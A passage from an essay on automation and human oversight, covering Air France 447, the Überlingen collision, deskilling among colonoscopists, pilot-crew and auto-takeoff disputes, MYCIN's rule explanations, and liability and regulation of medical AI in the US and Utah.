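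The captain was on his rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The French investigators' final report, published in 2012, found that valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The captain came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall, even though a warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

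The stall warning became misleading. Its designers had assumed that readings of the wing's angle were meaningless at measured speeds below 60 knots, so the software ignored them. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

The correct response to the original failure was simply to hold a suitable pitch and engine thrust, which keeps an aircraft at cruising height flying safely for some time. But the co-pilots had trained for unreliable airspeed only at lower altitudes, and had no training in flying by hand at cruising height. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of gap. The co-pilots had to understand the failure while flying an unfamiliar aircraft, after hours in which the autopilot had done nearly everything.

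The accident shows that an aircraft's design can depend on its crew for a task they have never practised. It doesn't show that people usually fail at flying without airspeed readings, because other crews had lost theirs in similar aircraft and landed safely. A system following a written rule to hold pitch and thrust until the readings recovered would probably have done better than these pilots.

### Überlingen: obeying the wrong instruction

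On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are about to come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two positions while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his display. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.

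The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller's screen did not show TCAS instructions, so he did not know he had contradicted one.

The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably also if the cargo aircraft had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller. The danger came from two sources of instructions with no clear rule about which had priority. The German investigators found the guidance incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001.

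International rules now require a pilot to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Regulators gave TCAS priority in this narrow task because it receives the other aircraft's data directly and coordinates the two responses within seconds. Airbus has also developed an autopilot function that can fly the manoeuvre TCAS instructs. Pilots can still disregard TCAS if following it would endanger the aircraft.

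Überlingen is good evidence that adding a person with authority to intervene can make a system less safe, but weaker evidence against controllers in general. Controllers normally keep aircraft far enough apart that TCAS rarely has to act, and this controller was working with much of his equipment unavailable.

### Skill lost through disuse

Bainbridge suspected that automatic plants relied on skills their operators had acquired before automation, and that the next generation would lack those skills. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* is one of the few to measure whether professionals lose skill after working with a program. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The system was a model trained on images, not a rule-based expert system.

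The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. If the patients were similar, that is about 60 fewer people with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined.

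The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the system to direct their attention, but workload or a change in the patients may also account for some of the fall. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and the doctors were busier in the second. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than the rate before anyone used it.

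A rule-based program that took over the same work might erode skill in a similar way, since the doctor would also get less practice, but this study did not test one. How much the loss matters also depends on the doctor's role. If the program is always available and more accurate than the doctor, losing the skill may matter little, much as few people now need to do long division. If the doctor is there to catch the program's mistakes, losing the skill removes the main reason for having the doctor.

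### Two pilots, or one

Airlines and unions are arguing about how many pilots to keep in the cockpit. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes an ITF leader as saying that "one pilot means no backup". The unions oppose the manufacturers' proposal to leave one pilot at the controls for part of a flight, which EASA's study could not show to be as safe as the current arrangement.

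ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* makes the unions' case in more detail. One pilot flies while the other monitors, they check each other's decisions, and either can take over if the other becomes ill. First officers also learn from the captains beside them. This argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because pilots would have nobody to learn from while flying alone.

The strongest evidence for a second pilot comes from cases of sudden illness, in which the other pilot has repeatedly saved the aircraft. The evidence for cross-checking is weaker. Air France 447 crashed even though it had two pilots in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and three for most of the descent. The campaign also claims that decades of research show the risks outweigh any economic benefit, but EASA's conclusions did not go that far.

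Both sides have money at stake. Airlines could save on crew costs, and manufacturers could sell aircraft that offer the saving. The unions want to protect jobs, and the campaign page describes smaller crews as the start of staff cuts in cabins, airports and control towers. These interests are a good reason to judge the safety argument by the evidence rather than by who makes it.

### An automatic take-off

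A second dispute concerns what the two pilots will do. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has developed an automatic take-off system for its E195-E2 airliner, and Brazil certified it in late November 2026. After the crew push the thrust levers forward, the system raises the nose and flies the initial climb without pilot input (Daleo, 2026, *Pilot Union Opposes Embraer's Auto Takeoff System*). The pilots still steer the aircraft along the runway, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. The system is control software, like an autopilot, rather than an expert system, but it raises the same question about the person's role.

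The US Federal Aviation Administration has not yet approved Embraer's automatic takeoff system, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the world's largest airline pilots' union, opposes the requirements the agency has proposed for it. Ryan (2026), in *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, quotes ALPA's objection that the system turns the pilot into "a monitor of an automated maneuver" when fast, skilled intervention may be necessary. The union wants pilots to be able to override the system immediately and to see and hear an alert if it malfunctions. It also questions how the system would handle an engine failure or wind shear, a sudden change in the wind.

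Embraer argues that automation reduces differences in technique between pilots. If every take-off follows nearly the same path, the aircraft may need less runway or may carry a heavier load from the same runway. The company also promises to make airlines more profitable. Szondy (2026), in *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff*, reports that the system is meant to reduce pilots' workload on demanding runways.

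Embraer's argument about consistency is plausible, for the same reason that a clerk with a formula often beat Meehl's clinicians. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention matters little here, since the manoeuvre is brief and both pilots are alert for it. Her points about manual skill and sudden takeover are much more relevant. Pilots who rarely raise the nose themselves will be less practised when the system fails, and they would have perhaps a second or two to react close to the ground.

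The extra payload could make taking over even harder. If an airline loads an aircraft to the limit of what the automatic system can lift from a short runway, a pilot who has to finish the take-off by hand may not have enough runway left. ALPA has asked Embraer to show that the aircraft meets the performance requirements under both manual and automatic control. That would address the problem, but it might also cancel some of the payload advantage that makes the system worth buying.

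ALPA's demand for proof of a "measurable safety benefit" is harder to justify. Regulators normally ask only for an equivalent level of safety, and an airline may reasonably want a system that is equally safe and more economical. But the union is right that nobody has published data showing that the system improves safety, even though this is one of the proposal's stated purposes. Flights under the Brazilian certificate could begin to provide that data if airlines record how often pilots intervene and what would have happened if they had not.

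## Explaining a decision and answering for a mistake

A good doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis, which the patient or another doctor can examine and dispute. The doctor also has to answer for a wrong diagnosis, perhaps by paying compensation or losing the right to practise. A program as accurate as a doctor might still be a poor replacement if it gave no reasons and nobody had to answer for its mistakes.

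*Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter on MYCIN, reports that 200 physicians in a survey ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program they could consult. This is evidence of what doctors would accept, but it doesn't show whether explanations help them catch mistakes.

### Asking MYCIN why, three times

When a user typed WHY, MYCIN showed the rule it was currently using, as in the meningitis session. Typing WHY again moved the explanation one step closer to the program's overall goal. HOW worked in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rules and answers behind it.

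William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, reproduces a typical session in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. The program asked whether a patient, J. Smith, was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times and received three rules:

- **RULE343.** A patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
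- **RULE395.** A patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- **RULE543.** If a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) and *Pseudomonas*.

The user then answered no. After the consultation, the user asked how the program had determined that Smith had not received steroids. The program cited RULE395 and the question about weakened defences.

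This explanation is useful because it shows that the program never asked about steroids, but inferred their absence from a general answer about the patient's defences. If the doctor had forgotten that Smith took steroid tablets, the printed rules would show where the mistake came in. MYCIN printed the rules its engine had used. A current language model can also print its reasoning, but that text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

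### What the rules leave out

Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a program called GUIDON. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. A student who asked why could get only the rule itself. Tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but nobody had put that into the knowledge base.

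The omission could matter to a patient as well as a student. Suppose tetracycline is the only available drug likely to save a six-year-old. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth would prescribe it anyway. Someone with only the rule could not tell whether it is meant to prevent stained teeth or a fatal reaction.

Clancey found that the rules also left their authors' assumptions unstated. One rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Its author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition only so that the program would not ask about alcoholism in children. A doctor reading the rule might mistake the condition for a medical finding about age.

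The order of the questions could be even less meaningful. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. If the question about alcohol came before the one about steroids, the reason might be that somebody had typed RULE535 before RULE543.

MYCIN could print a justification and a reference for some rules. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, RULE280 concerns patients with fungal meningitis who have visited an area where valley fever, a fungal infection, is common. If the patient is black, Asian or Indian, and several other conditions hold, the rule counts these facts as evidence against a different fungus, *Cryptococcus*. The stored justification is only that these patients are more susceptible to valley fever meningitis. The reader has to infer the rest, presumably that *Cryptococcus* is less likely because valley fever is more likely.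 Still, a doctor who doubted the claim about race would know what to check.

Clancey wrote a program that gave fuller reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site, multiply and cause symptoms. For example, it explained that alcoholics have weaker defences and may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs.

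But even a satisfying explanation can be wrong. Medical students learned to associate low sugar in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the sugar. Clancey notes that biological research had discredited this explanation, although it still helped students remember the rule. He also found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

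*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), a retrospective, describes such justifications as rationales written after the fact. They don't prove that a rule is right, but they help later readers interpret and improve it. That seems a fair standard for doctors' reasons too, though a colleague can keep questioning a doctor beyond the written reasons.

### Does a licensed person have to decide?

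People who want to keep a professional in charge often argue from responsibility:

1. If a decision harms someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. A program cannot answer for anything, since it has no money to pay and no licence to lose.
3. A licensed person must therefore make the decision, or at least approve it.

A person or company can answer for a decision that someone else made, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though they are reasonable. On international flights, an airline generally owes compensation up to a set limit if a passenger dies in an accident, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash.

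Compensation may not be enough for the families. US prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, a pilot, with deceiving the regulator about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him. Having pilots on board did not give the families anyone to hold responsible either, because the Lion Air pilots died with their passengers and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

A better argument for having a licensed person is that she can reject bad advice if she recognises it. A doctor who might lose her licence has a personal reason to do this for each patient, while a company may treat an occasional lawsuit as a cost of business.

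### The law in 1988 and now

In *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law* (summer 1988), Frank considered who would pay when an expert system caused an injury. Under American law, someone who provides a service is usually liable only for negligence, or taking less care than a reasonable person in that field would. Under strict liability, someone who sells a product can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even after taking every care. Courts had not yet decided which rule applied to software that injured people. Frank thought the choice should depend on how closely the supplier worked with the customer.

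Frank expected doctors to take the blame as long as programs only assisted them. A doctor who blamed the program for a patient's treatment would be admitting that she had let it practise medicine. She could sue the developer to recover what she had paid the patient, but would probably lose. A wrong diagnosis does not prove that a program is defective, because the law expects only reasonable diagnoses from doctors. She would also have to prove negligence, because she had lost only money, and courts generally reserved strict liability for injury and property damage. Frank predicted that liability would shift towards the programs' owners as the programs began to act independently.

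Frank also asked whether a program could be a witness. A witness has to affirm that the evidence is true, under threat of punishment for lying, and answer questions from both sides. Frank thought a person would have to take responsibility for the truth of a program's evidence. MYCIN could have answered some questions about its rules, but it could not have explained to a lawyer why tetracycline was unsafe for children, just as it could not explain this to Clancey's students.

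An Alabama case fits Frank's prediction about programs that assist. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that a patient's death led to a lawsuit involving a program that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The law is evidently still unsettled, however. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

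In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants developers to carry insurance, and hospitals to answer for harm from products they require doctors to use. The AMA has an obvious interest in this, but some of its examples are persuasive. For instance, a program might give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor might be unable to check what data it had received. Still, the argument from responsibility requires an accountable person, and a doctor with legal protection would no longer be one.

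Liability may also affect how doctors use a program. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article on medical AI policy, describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleeding, but 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. If real juries react similarly, a doctor takes a legal risk by overruling a program, so she may defer to it even when she disagrees, which would undermine the reason for keeping her involved.

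### The FDA's exemption for advice a doctor can check

American regulators also treat a program differently if a doctor can check its advice. The FDA regulates much diagnostic and treatment software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
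2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions with no basis in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced it on 6 January without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. The FDA replaced that version on 29 January with another, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

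Under current FDA guidance, a program that gives a doctor one specific recommendation can avoid enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other requirements. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

That is close to what MYCIN did, but MYCIN might not qualify. The FDA excludes programs intended for critical, urgent decisions, because a doctor probably won't have time to review the advice properly. Choosing drugs for meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism would probably count as urgent. The FDA similarly distinguishes a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, which it would regulate.

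Printing RULE545 would probably not be enough for independent review either. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the program, what evidence it uses, and how its logic applies to the patient. It also recommends that the program tell the doctor if expected information is missing. Developers may use other methods, but these recommendations cover some of what Clancey found missing from MYCIN. Learned models can qualify too, so readable rules do not automatically give an expert system an advantage.

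The exemption requires a program to let doctors review its advice, but they may still accept or dismiss that advice without reviewing it. An exempt program also reaches patients without the FDA's review, and if a court follows the reasoning in the Alabama case, the developer may not be liable for harm the program causes. The doctor could then be both the main safeguard and the main person a patient can sue.

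### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is letting Nolla Health reduce doctors' review of its app's prescriptions in stages. The app prescribes acne treatments applied to the skin for adults whose acne is not severe, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The starting price is $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

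| Stage | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Second stage, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| Third stage | Reviews a sample each week |

Nolla has disclosed only part of how the system works. The system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatment pathways that people approved in advance. The image analysis almost certainly relies on a learned model, since rules for recognising acne in a photograph would be very hard to write. It is unclear whether rules or a learned model choose the pathway, so a successful pilot programme would be evidence for a system limited to an approved list, but not for expert systems alone.

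The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A 4% disagreement rate would mean 20 patients out of 500. Agreement doesn't show that anyone's skin improved. By the 3/n formula, even if the system made no serious mistakes in 600 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be one in 200.

That may be acceptable for acne, because most mistakes would be mild and patients can stop using a cream. More serious mistakes are possible, such as treating another disease as acne or prescribing a pregnant woman a retinoid cream, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy. Weekly sampling would be a weak check on such rare mistakes. If one prescription in 1,000 contained one and physicians reviewed a tenth of all prescriptions, they would see about one of the ten mistakes in every 10,000 prescriptions.

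Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed and received the FDA's permission. The system does not seem to qualify for the exemption, because it analyses images and deals directly with patients.

The state's approach has already met resistance. In January 2026 another company, Doctronic, began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing promised in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. Nolla worked with the board before starting its own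 pilot.

### Making the company answer

Utah's AI office published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that would make companies answer for systems like Nolla's. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample or reviewing afterwards would not count. By that definition, only the first 100 acne patients get meaningful review.

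The proposal would still let a system act without meaningful review under a temporary agreement with the state. But whoever controlled the system, including the developer, would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue for malpractice and recover the full amount from any one of those parties. Someone would therefore be answerable for mistakes, without a licensed person having to make each decision.

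The law would not settle what a patient has to prove. A jury asked to decide whether a prescription was reasonable will probably want to know why the system chose it. A record of the rules and answers behind the prescription would help, and a learned model might not provide one.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go further and license companies to diagnose and prescribe without human supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would start with a two-year provisional licence and receive a full one if its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. The test is sensible, but if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Patients could then depend on a system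 that nobody outside the company had shown to be safe. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither state passed one.
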